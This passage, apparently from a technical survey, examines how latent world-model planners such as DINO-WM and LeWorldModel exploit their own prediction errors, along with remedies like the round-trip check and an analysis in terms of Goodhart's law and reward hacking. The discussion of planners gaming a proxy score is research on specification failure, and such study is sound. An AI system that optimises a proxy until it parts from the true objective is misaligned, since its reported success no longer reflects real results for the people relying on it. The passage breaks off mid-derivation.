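RC-aux improved LeWorldModel on Wall, but its own comparison lists DINO-WM 12 points higher, at 96%. That figure comes from Zhou and colleagues, who tested 50 pairs of starts and goals with a planner that used ordinary latent distance and replanned regularly. Without replanning, it reached 74%. The problems and planner settings differ from those for RC-aux, so the 12-point gap does not precisely measure which method is better. Still, the result shows that a planner can often get round a wall without a reachability classifier.

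The amount of detail in the representation may matter more. DINO-WM represents each image as 196 patches of 384 numbers, over 75,000 numbers in total, whereas LeWorldModel uses only 192 numbers per image. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the patches with a single vector per image, success on Wall fell from 96% to 58%, not far above LeWorldModel's 50.4%.

That detail makes scoring plans slow. On PushT, DINO-WM needed 4.5 seconds to score 512 candidate plans, while RC-aux scored 1,024 in 0.035 seconds. The classifier adds less than a millisecond and makes the model less than 4% larger. RC-aux also succeeded more often than DINO-WM on Reacher (87.2%, compared with 79.0%) and on PushT (90.8%, compared with 74.0% for DINO-WM using images alone).

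### Goals beyond the rollout

A LeWorldModel rollout covers 25 actions, so goals 25 steps away are just close enough for the discount to apply. For a goal 50 steps away, a perfect classifier would return 0 for every plan at the start of the attempt. The planner would then rely on latent distance, which is least informative for distant goals.

Zhao and colleagues tested RC-aux at two longer offsets. On TwoRoom, success fell from the published 98.0% to 66.3% at the first and 21.5% at the second. On Reacher, it fell only from 87.2% to 85.5% and 81.7%. The TwoRoom results are what one would expect from the formula, but success rates alone don't show what the classifier returned on those problems. The trajectory reachability model of Liangyu Li and colleagues estimates a number of steps rather than whether the goal can be reached within one budget, so it can still rank plans when none of them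 brings the goal within reach.

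## Plans that rely on the model's mistakes about transitions

Even if the score were an exact count of the steps to the goal, the plan through the wall of the U-shaped corridor would score perfectly, because the model wrongly predicts that it ends at the goal, where no steps remain. A better distance or step count cannot correct this mistake because it is calculated from the state the model predicts. The search adds to the problem because it looks for plans that score well, and so also finds plans that do so only because the model is wrong.

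### How searching selects for errors

A candidate can have a low predicted cost because it really ends near the goal or because the model underestimates its cost. CEM ranks candidates by predicted cost alone, so it keeps both kinds. Suppose one random candidate in a thousand is bad but has a lower predicted cost than every good plan. A pass of 300 independent candidates has a 26% chance of including at least one of these, and thirty such passes, or 9,000 candidates, have a 99.99% chance. A planner that keeps the candidate with the lowest predicted cost would probably have a good plan after one pass and almost certainly a bad one after thirty.

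Errors also matter more as the candidates become alike. Suppose the candidates' true costs have variance $V$ and the model's errors have variance $E$, both normally distributed and independent of each other. If two candidates differ by 1 in predicted cost, their true costs differ on average by

$$\frac{V}{V+E}.$$

With $V = 6$ and $E = 1$, about 86% of a predicted difference is real. If CEM narrows the candidates until $V = 0.8$ while $E$ stays at 1, only 44% is real. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this share for DINO-WM on the Wall task by executing 50 candidates from a given pass. The share was 85% at pass 10 and 44% at pass 20.

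A falling share explains why more search improves plans less and less, but not why plans get worse. As long as the share is positive, a lower predicted cost still means a lower true cost on average. For the true cost to rise, the errors have to grow during the search, for instance because the search moves towards action sequences unlike any in the recordings.

### An attack on the agent's own model

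Researchers knew about this effect before latent planners became common. In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) called planning "effectively an adversarial attack against the agent's own forward model". A planner alters actions until a model predicts a chosen outcome, just as an adversarial attack alters an image until a classifier gives it a chosen wrong label. Boney and colleagues argued that a more efficient optimiser is more likely to find a bad plan.

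One of their examples was a simulated chemical reactor with three valves. They trained a model on about half a million steps of operation, then used 10,000 gradient steps to find a 300-step plan that would raise production quickly. The plan changed the valves abruptly, the real outcome was far from the predicted one, and the pressure exceeded its limit. This happened even though there was a large amount of data and only three controls.

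Their remedy was a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to remove added noise from short pieces of recorded trajectories. It changes unfamiliar pieces much more than familiar ones, so the size of the change can serve as a penalty. On Half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the penalty raised CEM's average return from 10,955 to 12,967, although the standard deviations were around 3,000. Planning with the gradient method Adam failed completely without the penalty and reached 12,796 with it. The penalty also discourages exploration. When the agent learned from its own attempts, its performance stopped improving after about ten episodes.

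### Executing the plan after every pass

Most tests of latent planners measure only whether an episode succeeds with replanning, so a bad plan can go unnoticed if a later search corrects it. Tian, Wen and Li ran one search per problem and executed the current plan from the same start after each pass. They call a plan *genuine* if it reaches the goal and *adversarial* if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails.

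The name comes from a comparison with images. In one example, a mosaic of coloured blocks, optimised against an image classifier, gets the label "tabby cat" with a probability of 0.99. In planning, the actions correspond to the image, the goal to the label, and the predicted cost to the classifier's score.

The experiments tested DINO-WM on 148 Wall problems and LeWorldModel on 200 Cube problems and 200 TwoRoom problems, using the released weights for both models. CEM ran with its usual 300 candidates and 30 passes. The last two columns of the table below come from a variant that limits every sampled action to the range in the training data.

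| Task | Success at best pass | Success after 30 passes | Solved at some pass, then lost | Success, actions limited | Lost, actions limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 56% | 39% | 52% | 52% | 37% |
| Cube | 68% | 64% | 16% | 61% | 16% |
| TwoRoom | 80% | 77% | 7% | 70% | 1% |

On Wall, success peaked after 11 passes and fell to 28% when the search continued for 60. On the three tasks, the predicted latent distance to the goal kept falling, by a factor of 30 to 200 over the usual search. The latent distance to the goal from the image the agent actually reached fell at first, then levelled off or rose.

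These measurements rule out a search failure for most of the lost problems. The search had already found a working plan, and the failing plan that replaced it had a lower predicted cost in every lost problem where the two could be compared (61 on Wall and 21 on Cube). A ranking shortcut is also an unlikely cause on Wall, because the later plans scored worse on the same latent distance when it was computed from their real outcomes.

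Tian, Wen and Li call the share of lost problems the *adversarial rate*. It counts a problem as solved if any of the thirty plans solves it, and it leaves out problems that later passes gain, so it differs from the loss in overall success. On Wall, at least one plan worked on 122 of the 148 problems (82%), although no single pass solved more than 56%. Some of the early successes may have been lucky.

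Tian, Wen and Li applied the test to thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, and in the other six it failed on at most 8%. Both planners (CEM and MPPI) and all three world models (LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and JEPA-WM) had high failure rates on some tasks. Four of the seven high rates were on the Wall task.

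### Why a bad plan looks like a good one

The simplest remedy would be to detect bad plans and reject them. Tian, Wen and Li tested several warning scores on problems that CEM had already solved. They measured how often each score ranked a failing plan as more suspicious than a successful one. Guessing would achieve 50%.

| Warning score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 51% | 55% |
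| Distance of predicted endpoint from training data | 47% | 46% |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 56% | 63% |
| Largest action in the plan | 61% | 50% |
| Share of actions outside the training range | 63% | 56% |

Predicted cost is nearly useless for detecting adversarial plans because the search has already made it low for every plan that survives. Novelty scores also fail because they flag predictions unlike the training data, whereas the search favours predictions that resemble the goal, which is an ordinary image. For all but one adversarial plan on Wall and 95% of those on Cube, the predicted endpoint was as close to the training data as a real frame is.

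The actions make adversarial plans slightly easier to detect, at least on Wall, where many of these plans use unusually large actions. Limiting the actions reduced the number of lost problems there but did not eliminate them. On Cube, only 3% of the actions were outside the training range even without the limit. The model mispredicts particular combinations of ordinary actions, and no limit on single actions can exclude those combinations. On Cube and TwoRoom, the limit lowered overall success.

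*Back on Track* (2026) uses a softer restriction for robots that already have a trained controller. Its planner samples candidates around the action the controller proposes. The planner then exploits model errors less, but can still do so.

### Reading the actions back

Unlike an adversarial image, a plan includes the actions that are supposed to produce the predicted states. In *ACID*, Seo, Kim and Kwak (2026) use these actions to test whether a predicted path is realistic. They train an *inverse dynamics model*, a network that infers the action between two successive latents. During planning, the network infers actions from the predicted latents, and the planner adds a penalty where these differ from the planned actions. Seo and colleagues report consistent improvements across four world models and six tasks.

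Tian, Wen and Li found a difficulty with models that predict one latent for every block of five actions. In an open room, a block affects where the agent ends up only through the sum of its movements, so the next latent doesn't depend on their order or on how the total is divided among them. A network trained to output a block by minimising squared error therefore returns the average of all blocks that fit.

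Suppose an agent moves along a line, and a planned block is (3, −1, 2, 0, 1). Its sum is 5, and the model correctly predicts a movement of 5 units. If blocks with this sum average (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), the network reads back those five numbers. The squared difference from the planned block is 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 10, so a correct plan gets a penalty merely for being uneven. In general, for a block $a$ and a reading $\hat a$,

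$$\lVert \hat a - a \rVert^2 = \tfrac{1}{5}\,\lVert s(\hat a) - s(a) \rVert^2 + \lVert \hat a^{\perp} - a^{\perp} \rVert^2,$$

where $s$ adds up the five actions and $\perp$ marks what is left after subtracting their mean from each. The first part is zero in the example, and the second accounts for the entire penalty.

On TwoRoom, a network that predicted the sum explained 96% of its variation on held-out data. A network that predicted the five separate actions did slightly worse than always guessing the average, and one with more than twenty times as many parameters was hardly better. Tian, Wen and Li therefore compare only the sums. For a plan of $H$ blocks, their *round-trip check* computes

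$$r(a) = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \lVert g(\hat z_k, \hat z_{k+1}) - s(a_k) \rVert^2,$$

where $g$ is the inverse dynamics model. The planner then minimises

$$C(a) + \beta\,\frac{\sigma(C)}{\sigma(r)}\, r(a).$$

The two standard deviations, computed over the candidates in the current pass, put the cost and the penalty on the same scale. ACID introduced this normalisation. The weight $\beta$ is the only setting, and Tian, Wen and Li chose it for each task using about 50 separate problems.

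The penalty only has to outweigh a failing plan's advantage in predicted cost, so it does not have to identify every bad plan. Suppose a failing plan has a predicted cost of 2 and a mismatch of 5, and a working plan has a predicted cost of 6 and a mismatch of 1. If the mismatch has a weight of 1, the totals are equal, and any greater weight makes the planner choose the working plan.

A small mismatch does not prove that a movement is possible. In the U-shaped corridor, the model predicts that "right" moves the agent one unit to the right, through the wall. A network that infers actions from the change in position would infer "right", and the plan would get no penalty. But a real network has not been trained on transitions through the wall, so its output there is hard to predict. Standing still also passes the check. Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) studied the same kind of agreement in models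 that predict both actions and future images. The agreement separated successful from failed attempts on many tasks, but failed attempts in which little moved could also look consistent.

### Where the check helps and where it harms

With CEM on Wall, the round-trip check raised the final plan's success rate from 39% to 76% and cut the adversarial rate from 52% to 10%. At pass 20, 80% of a difference in predicted cost was real, compared with 44% without the check. The table gives results for all thirteen combinations without replanning. For MPPI, the adversarial rate is for the mean plan and the success rates are for a sampled plan, as in the released code.

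| World model | Task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success alone | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWorldModel | Reacher | CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 14% | 71% | 75% |
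| LeWorldModel | PushT | CEM | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | CEM | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM | PushT | CEM | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM | PushT | CEM | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 0% | 100% | 92% |

The gain tends to grow with the adversarial rate. In five of the six combinations with low rates, success was lower with the check, so Tian, Wen and Li advise against adding it to those planners. The gain on Reacher may be small because the effects of its joint torques do not simply add up within a block. The adversarial rate there may also include ranking shortcuts, because the test counts every lost problem regardless of cause.

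The results for LeWorldModel broadly agree with the oracle tests of the neighbourhood graph. On TwoRoom, few plans with LeWorldModel are adversarial, and replacing the learned predictor with the simulator did not help in the oracle tests. On Cube, the check raises success, as correct predictions did in those tests.

Comparing only the sums also worked better than comparing single actions. The "single actions" row below uses ACID's target and published weights but the same small network as the round-trip check, so it does not fully reproduce ACID.

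| Planner | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom | Wall, replanning | Cube, replanning | TwoRoom, replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 39% | 64% | 77% | 88% | 70% | 85% |
| CEM, single actions | 64% | 71% | 78% | 76% | 75% | 83% |
| CEM, sums | 76% | 79% | 81% | 89% | 81% | 87% |

With replanning, only Cube shows a large gain. Wall's released protocol stops each search after 10 passes, just before the plans start to get worse, and allows more than one plan. The check was ahead of ordinary CEM by 66% to 54% after the first plan, but ordinary CEM caught up after the second. A search that would fail if it ran longer can therefore still have a high published success rate.

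Other remedies were less effective. On Wall, stopping CEM at its best pass gave a success rate of 56%, and using three times as many candidates gave 45%. Penalizing disagreement among five predictors, a common safeguard in reinforcement learning, gave 61%. The round-trip check added at most 3.1% to the planning time, and its network trained in 15 minutes or less.

### A labelling error behind the worst case

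Tian, Wen and Li traced the high rate on Wall to a fault in DINO-WM's released training data. The agent moves two units per unit of action in the images, but only one in the stored positions that accompany them. The model learned both step sizes. Its error on held-out recordings looked normal because those recordings contain the same contradiction.

As a result, the model predicts only half the distance that an action moves the agent, such as ten units when the agent really moves twenty. The adversarial plans use actions that are too large, which the model predicts will bring the agent to the goal. The round-trip check detects the mismatch between the predicted states and the size of the actions.

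Correcting the model's training labels removed most of the problem. After further training on positions corrected with the simulator, DINO-WM reached 82% with ordinary CEM, and its adversarial rate fell to 5%. With positions read from the images instead, the figures were 85% and 3%. On a set of 50 problems, the model reached 84% after further training on corrected labels but only 42% after the same training on the original labels, so extra training alone does not explain the improvement.

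The most extreme numbers therefore come from a model with an unusual defect. They show how thoroughly a search can exploit a systematic error, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens with clean data. The labelling error does not explain LeWorldModel's failures on Cube, where the adversarial rate was 16% to 17%.

### Regions where the predicted cost is too low

You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, give a general account of how much such errors can cost. Let $D(a)$ be the true latent distance to the goal after plan $a$, without squaring, and $\hat D(a)$ the predicted one. The planner chooses $\hat a$, which has the lowest predicted distance, while $a^\star$ is truly the best. If no prediction is off by more than $\gamma$, then

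$$D(\hat a) \;\le\; \hat D(\hat a) + \gamma \;\le\; \hat D(a^\star) + \gamma \;\le\; D(a^\star) + 2\gamma.$$

The chosen plan can be worse than the best candidate by at most twice the model's largest error on any candidate. The average error on recorded data doesn't limit this gap, because a model could predict every recorded transition exactly and still be wrong by any amount on the action sequences that a planner tries.

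You, Zhang and colleagues argue that only underestimates do harm. They call a plan that looks best but is really bad a *hole*, and they contrast holes with plans that the model overrates in cost, which the planner simply avoids. Their own inequality is less one-sided. Written out, it is

$$D(\hat a) - D(a^\star) \;\le\; \underbrace{D(\hat a) - \hat D(\hat a)}_{\text{chosen plan underrated}} + \underbrace{\hat D(a^\star) - D(a^\star)}_{\text{best plan overrated}}.$$

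Suppose the best plan reaches the goal but has a predicted distance of 6, and another plan has a correctly predicted distance of 5. The planner chooses the second plan and ends 5 units from the goal, although the model didn't underestimate either distance. Underestimates are still the greater danger in a long search, because a search through thousands of bad plans has thousands of chances to find one whose distance is underestimated enough for it to be chosen. An overestimate matters only if it affects one of the few good plans.

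The corridor is a counterexample to another part of the theory, the claim that a predictor with purely linear dynamics has no holes because its squared predicted cost forms a single bowl. A predictor that always adds the action to the position is linear, and it predicts that "right" passes through the wall. The bowl has only one lowest point, but the agent cannot reach it by following that plan.

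The experiments support the point about average error better than they support the theory of holes. You, Zhang and colleagues trained LeWorldModel-type models on PushT with three random seeds. The models had similar errors on held-out data, between 0.0089 and 0.0103, but their success rates were 78%, 84% and 92%. Across all runs on PushT and TwoRoom, the rank correlation between this error and success was 0.024. The correlation with success was 0.62 for a measure of how well predictions matched the outcomes of plans that the planner might try. Yet choosing models by that measure did not work better than choosing them by success itself.

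The theory also suggests that training on longer rollouts of recorded actions should not help, because it does not cover the regions outside the data. But on PushT, such training raised average success from 84.7% to 91.3%. One weak seed accounts for part of the difference, and You, Zhang and colleagues say five seeds would be needed to settle whether the training helps.

They propose dealing with holes either by collecting data there or by adding a penalty that grows with distance from the recorded data. The results from Wall and Cube suggest that such a penalty must take actions into account. The predicted endpoints of adversarial plans already lie close to recorded data, so a penalty based on those endpoints would hardly affect the plans. The combination of a state and an action may be what is unfamiliar, and the denoising autoencoder and the round-trip check both examine that combination.

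### Changing the model instead of the score

The most direct repair seems to be collecting data where the planner goes wrong. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) tested this on DINO-WM in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*. Their method, which they call online world modeling, executes a gradient-based planner's actions in the simulator and trains the model on the resulting transitions.

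Their second method, adversarial world modeling, needs no simulator. For each recorded transition, it finds a small change to the latent and the action that increases the prediction error, then trains the model to predict the recorded next latent anyway:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\, \max_{\delta_z,\, \delta_a} \big\lVert \mathrm{pred}_\theta(z_t + \delta_z,\; a_t + \delta_a) - z_{t+1} \big\rVert_2^2.$$

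A single gradient step finds the changes approximately, within a maximum size. The method makes the predictions less sensitive to small changes, so the cost varies more smoothly as the planner adjusts its actions. It does not work out where the altered action would really have led.

The results below all use replanning.

| Task | Gradient planning, original model | After online training | After adversarial training | CEM, original model |
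|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| PushT | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Reacher | 42% | – | 76% | 66% |

Data from the planner's own mistakes helped only on PointMaze and did not reduce the gap between predicted and real costs, whereas adversarial training did. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that better coverage alone is not enough, because an uneven cost surface has many local minima where the planner can get stuck. Their experiment does not show how much of the benefit of smoothing comes from fewer exploitable errors and how much from an easier search.

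Agrawal and colleagues also found practically no gap between predicted and real costs for CEM on 50 PointMaze problems with DINO-WM, and described CEM as more robust than gradient planning. Tian, Wen and Li likewise found no adversarial plans from CEM on 50 PointMaze problems with the same model. However, CEM's apparent robustness in this setting does not carry over to Wall.

### Starting from a demonstrated plan

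In one PushT example from *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera), CEM found a plan with a latent cost of 4.40, below the 4.75 of the expert's recorded actions, but the plan's largest action was 2.32 times the expert's largest. Their planner, LEAP, makes several changes at once: it starts from a plan proposed by a network trained on expert actions, improves it with a gradient method, limits the result to the allowed actions, and adds a second cost. For this cost, a decoder turns the last two predicted latents into numbers such as positions and angles, and the planner compares these with the goal's numbers.

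With LeWorldModel's released weights, goals 25 steps away and a budget of 50, LEAP had an average success rate of 94.8% over four tasks of 100 trials each, compared with 77.5% for CEM. On Cube, the success rate was 100% with LEAP and 62% with CEM.

Most of the gain does not depend on the second cost. In a smaller comparison with 50 trials per task, CEM averaged 77.0% and the full method 96.5%. Without the second cost, the new planner reached 91.0% by minimising the ordinary latent distance. About 14 of the 19.5 points must therefore come from the proposed starting plan, the gradient method and the limits on actions, though Pham and Bera do not separate their effects.

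The second cost also protects only partly against prediction shortcuts, because the decoder uses the same predicted latents as the distance. If the model mistakenly places the agent at the goal, the decoder may well output the goal's position. The second cost is better suited to correcting ranking shortcuts in which the distance gives too little weight to position. It also requires the goal's state as numbers, which a robot with only a goal image does not have.

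### How much search is enough

If longer searches find more of the model's mistakes, shorter ones should sometimes do as well or better. Li, Li and colleagues (2026, *How Much Planning Is Enough?*) reduced the number of candidates separately for each model and task, checking on development problems that the success rate stayed close to that of a full search. With LeWorldModel on Cube, the success rate was 74% with 13.3% of the usual candidates and 71% with all of them. On PushT, it was 88% with half and 85% with all. These differences are too small to show that the extra search did harm, but they do show that it was unnecessary.

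The difference was larger for INTACT, a model that proposes actions and then refines them by search. On Reacher, it succeeded 85% of the time with the full search and 100% of the time with 3.3% of the usual candidates, about one pass. A short search probably stays close to the proposed actions, so it would have fewer chances to exploit errors. But Fast-LeWM, a faster variant of LeWorldModel, fell from 95% to 89% on PushT when its search shrank to 26.7% of its usual size.

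In *When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models*, Chen (2026) isolated the effect of a single decision. The planner was a small network that improves a PushT plan through repeated updates. Chen replayed the first ten commands of an attempt, then gave the next search 4, 8 or 12 updates and every later search 8. The test covered eight scenes with each of two related world models, for sixteen cases in all.

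The planner succeeded in nine cases with 4 updates, eight with 8 and seven with 12. No attempt that failed with fewer updates succeeded with more. The two attempts that succeeded at first but failed with more updates were in the same scene, so the evidence that extra updates do harm comes from only one of the eight scenes. In that scene, as the attempts went from success to failure, the predicted cost fell from 19.7 to 10.3 for one model and from 21.7 to 7.5 for the other.

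That pattern would fit a prediction shortcut, but Chen lists several other possible causes, including the latent distance, contact with the block and the later searches. Executing both plans and comparing how far from the goal each actually ends in latent space would help distinguish wrong predictions from a misleading distance.

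## How far this is a case of Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone uses it for control. As Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) recount in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Keith Hoskin later reworded this and Marilyn Strathern popularised his version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A planner that minimises latent distance turns a measure into a target, so latent shortcuts look like examples of Goodhart's law. Whether they are matters in practice because the usual remedy, optimising less, helps against only some of them.

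A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of the thing they want. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can make a proxy fail. The examples below, all about height and basketball, come from Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*.

| Variant | How the proxy fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for the proxy also selects for noise | The tallest candidate is probably not the best player |
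| Extremal | Extreme values of the proxy occur in unusual conditions, where the old relationship no longer holds | The tallest person on record needed leg braces to walk |
| Causal | The proxy and the goal are correlated, but changing the proxy does not change the goal | Someone who wants to be taller takes up basketball |
| Adversarial | Someone with different aims manipulates the proxy | Hopeful players lie about their height |

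### Which variants affect a planner

In a prediction shortcut, the proxy is the predicted cost, the goal is a low real cost, and the two differ by the prediction error. Some of this is regressional Goodhart, because any search for low predicted costs favours plans whose costs the model underestimates. But independent, normally distributed errors would only have slowed the improvement in real cost, whereas on the Wall task the real cost rose late in the search, so something else must have contributed.

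The extremal variant explains that rise better. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a form of it called "model insufficiency", in which a learned relationship is roughly right where the data lie and gets less accurate as selection moves away from them. DINO-WM's fault on Wall fits this description. The model predicts half the real movement, so its error grows with the size of the action and matters little until the search selects large actions.

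The adversarial variant of Goodhart's law does not apply, even though Tian, Wen and Li call the failing plans "adversarial". That variant requires a second agent with its own aims, whereas here the planner's own search finds the errors.

The causal variant of Goodhart's law could produce ranking shortcuts in tasks such as Cube. In the recorded data, when the arm is in the pose shown in the goal image, it has usually just carried the cube to its target. A planner could lower the latent distance by moving an empty arm into that pose and leaving the cube behind. The plan would fail even though the model had predicted its result correctly. The tests on Cube do not show how often this happens.

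### The argument in three premises

The case for treating latent shortcuts as examples of Goodhart's law rests on three premises:

1. In ordinary cases, the proxy tracks the goal.
2. The search selects plans by the proxy.
3. As selection gets stronger, the proxy and the goal part.

Prediction shortcuts can meet all three conditions. On Wall, predicted cost was a good guide early in the search, and CEM selected plans by it. Success then fell from pass to pass while the predicted cost kept improving.

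Many planners rarely reach that point, though, including those in six of the thirteen combinations that Tian, Wen and Li tested. Other failures come from optimising the proxy too little. Jia and colleagues compared the planner's plans with known solutions again, this time on PushT trajectories that the models had not seen in training. In 29 of 34 failures with DINO-WM and 23 of 28 with JEPA-WM, the known solution scored better than the planner's plan on the planner's own cost function, so a better search using the same proxy could have avoided these failures.

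They also executed 900 of the candidates from each search on their 64 development tasks. The lowest-cost candidate succeeded on 44 tasks, and a perfect choice among the same candidates would have succeeded on only 47, so choosing by the proxy lost at most three tasks.

Yin and colleagues tested an improved sampling method that also left the cost unchanged, and it avoided more than half of the failures. It helped in 19 of 22 settings. The only statistically significant loss came from a planner whose samples left the range of the training data, where an extremal failure would be most likely.

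Ranking shortcuts fit Goodhart's law less well. On the TwoRoom map that You et al. examined, latent distance was already uninformative far from the goal, so there was no useful relationship there for selection to weaken. Stronger selection also made little difference, even with four times as many candidates.

One result does look like Goodhart's law. With perfect predictions, the TwoRoom planner could minimize the real latent distance more exactly, but its success rate fell slightly. This drop is small compared with the same planner's gain from using a better distance.

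### A measure that works only near the goal

The best argument for classing ranking shortcuts as extremal relies on a second form of the extremal variant. Manheim and Garrabrant call this form a "change in regime", in which the proxy relates to the goal differently in different regions. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low at speeds above those it was built for. Similarly, latent distance is reliable over the short range on which LeWorldModel trains and unreliable beyond it.

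TwoRoom differs from extremal Goodhart in how the planner gets into the unreliable region. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes extremal Goodhart as a case in which "optimization pushes you outside the range where the correlation exists". In TwoRoom, the agent starts outside that range because the tester has chosen a distant goal, so the distance is misleading before the planner has selected anything.

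The shortcut also differs from an extremal failure, in which the proxy breaks down at its best values, as height does as a proxy for basketball ability in the tallest person on record. Latent distance is most reliable at its best values. If the predictions are correct, a score near zero usually means that the agent has reached the goal. Latent distance is less reliable at middling scores, when no plan within the horizon can reach zero. Optimising harder by using longer plans fixed the ranking shortcut in the U-shaped corridor, whereas optimising harder would make an extremal failure worse.

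The reply works better as a criticism of designers than as an explanation of the search. Good results with goals 25 steps away encouraged people to use the same distance measure for goals 100 steps away. That extrapolation was a mistake, but the planner's selection did not cause it.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses two terms that separate the cases more clearly. It defines *misspecification* as a proxy's failure to preserve the order of the true objective. It also cites a stricter definition of *reward hacking* by Skalse and colleagues, which requires that optimising the proxy make the true objective worse. Every ranking shortcut involves misspecification, but only some leave the agent worse off. In Singh's tests, for example, most failed attempts at distant goals ended farther from the goal than they began.

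The choice of remedy depends on the type of failure. *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends dealing with extremal failures by choosing an option with a high proxy value, but not one so high that it leads into unfamiliar conditions. Ending the search early on Wall follows that advice and helps. In TwoRoom, a shorter search still uses a distance that guides the planner to the wrong part of the room, so the planner needs a different measure or a longer horizon.

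### Robots that plan against learned preferences

The closest parallel to a latent planner is a robot that searches for actions rated highly by a learned model of human preferences. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured how such a search affects the true objective. At each step, their planner takes the next 20 actions from a *cloned policy*, a network that imitates recorded behaviour, and adds random noise to them to create 256 plans. It scores the plans and executes the first action of their weighted average, as in MPPI. A gentle search weights the plans similarly, while a hard search gives nearly all the weight to those with the highest scores.

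The scoring network learns from pairs of short clips in which a labeller has marked the better one. Crowd workers labelled clips of two simulated walkers, HalfCheetah and Hopper. For the robot-arm tasks, the labels came either from a program that makes occasional mistakes or from Bakshi and Bose, who judged the clips blind. In the main experiments, the real simulator predicts the outcome of every plan, so errors in a learned world model do not affect the results.

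The table gives the true return (the total reward over an episode) and, for the arm, the number of successful runs.

| Planner | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate-slide, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no planner | 412 | 502 | 898 (10/10) | 898 (10/10) | 1,111 (10/10) |
| Learned score, gentle search | 480 | 468 | 707 (18/20) | 851 (20/20) | 950 (20/20) |
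| Learned score, hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 (11/20) | 216 (0/20) | 436 (15/20) |
| True reward, hard search | 980 | 396 | 1,090 (10/10) | 1,090 (10/10) | 1,139 (10/10) |

With a learned score, hard search did worse than gentle search in every column. With human labels, the return ended 76% below that of the cloned policy, and the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. Hard search with the true reward beat the cloned policy everywhere except on Hopper. There the walker often falls after the 20 steps that a plan covers, so even a perfect score for those steps doesn't account for the fall.

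On labelled pairs kept out of training, the scoring networks agreed with the labels 75% to 97% of the time, so this usual check did not reveal a problem. The network trained on human drawer labels had the highest agreement but gave the worst planning results.

The network's weakness came from the 55 pairs, out of 300, that the labeller could not order. When Bakshi and Bose ordered all 300 by true return instead, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. It did equally well when they dropped 55 pairs at random. When they kept only the pairs that the labeller had decided, also ordered by true return, hard search never opened the drawer. The planner had to choose between close cases using a network that had learned from clear ones. In the recorded episode, the arm pulled about 10 cm short of the handle.

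Search helped on a window-opening task, raising the return from 295 to between 375 and 392, however many labels the network had. With 2,000 synthetic labels, hard search became safe on the drawer task (a return of 948) but not on plate-slide (319).

In these failures, as in ranking shortcuts, the predictions are correct and the score is wrong. But they fit Goodhart's pattern much more closely than the TwoRoom failures do. The score works on ordinary recorded behaviour, and the search starts from a policy that already succeeds, so searching can make performance worse. LeWorldModel's search, by contrast, starts from random actions. A faulty score can therefore produce a Goodhart effect as readily as a faulty prediction can, if selection leads the planner from comparisons the score gets right to ones it gets wrong.

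In Bakshi and Bose's drawer experiment with synthetic labels, the network's own estimate of the episode rose while the true return fell. In one example, the hand moved into a part of the workspace that the recordings did not cover. They interpret this as the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. With human labels, and on plate-slide, the estimate fell too. They suggest that the planner kept choosing plans that looked good at first but no longer did when it replanned. Neither explanation has been proven.

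### How much of an apparent gain can be false

Bakshi and Bose also derive a limit on how far a score can mislead a planner. Suppose there are $N$ plans. Plan $i$ has true return $J_i$ and score $\hat J_i$, so the score's error is $e_i = \hat J_i - J_i$. Without a search, every plan has weight $1/N$. The planner multiplies the weight of plan $i$ by a factor $w_i$, and these factors average 1. The apparent gain and the true gain over equal weights are

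$$\hat\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (w_i - 1)\,\hat J_i, \qquad \Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (w_i - 1)\,J_i.$$

The difference between them depends only on the errors. Because the terms $w_i - 1$ add up to zero, subtracting the average error $\bar e$ from each $e_i$ changes nothing, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$|\hat\Delta - \Delta| = \left| \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (w_i - 1)(e_i - \bar e) \right| \le \sigma_e\, s, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (w_i - 1)^2}.$$

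Here $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the errors across the plans, and $s$ measures how far the planner has moved from equal weights. A score that overrates every plan by the same amount does no harm, because $\sigma_e$ is then zero.

If the planner spreads its weight evenly over the best $k$ plans, those plans have $w_i = N/k$ and the others have $w_i = 0$, so

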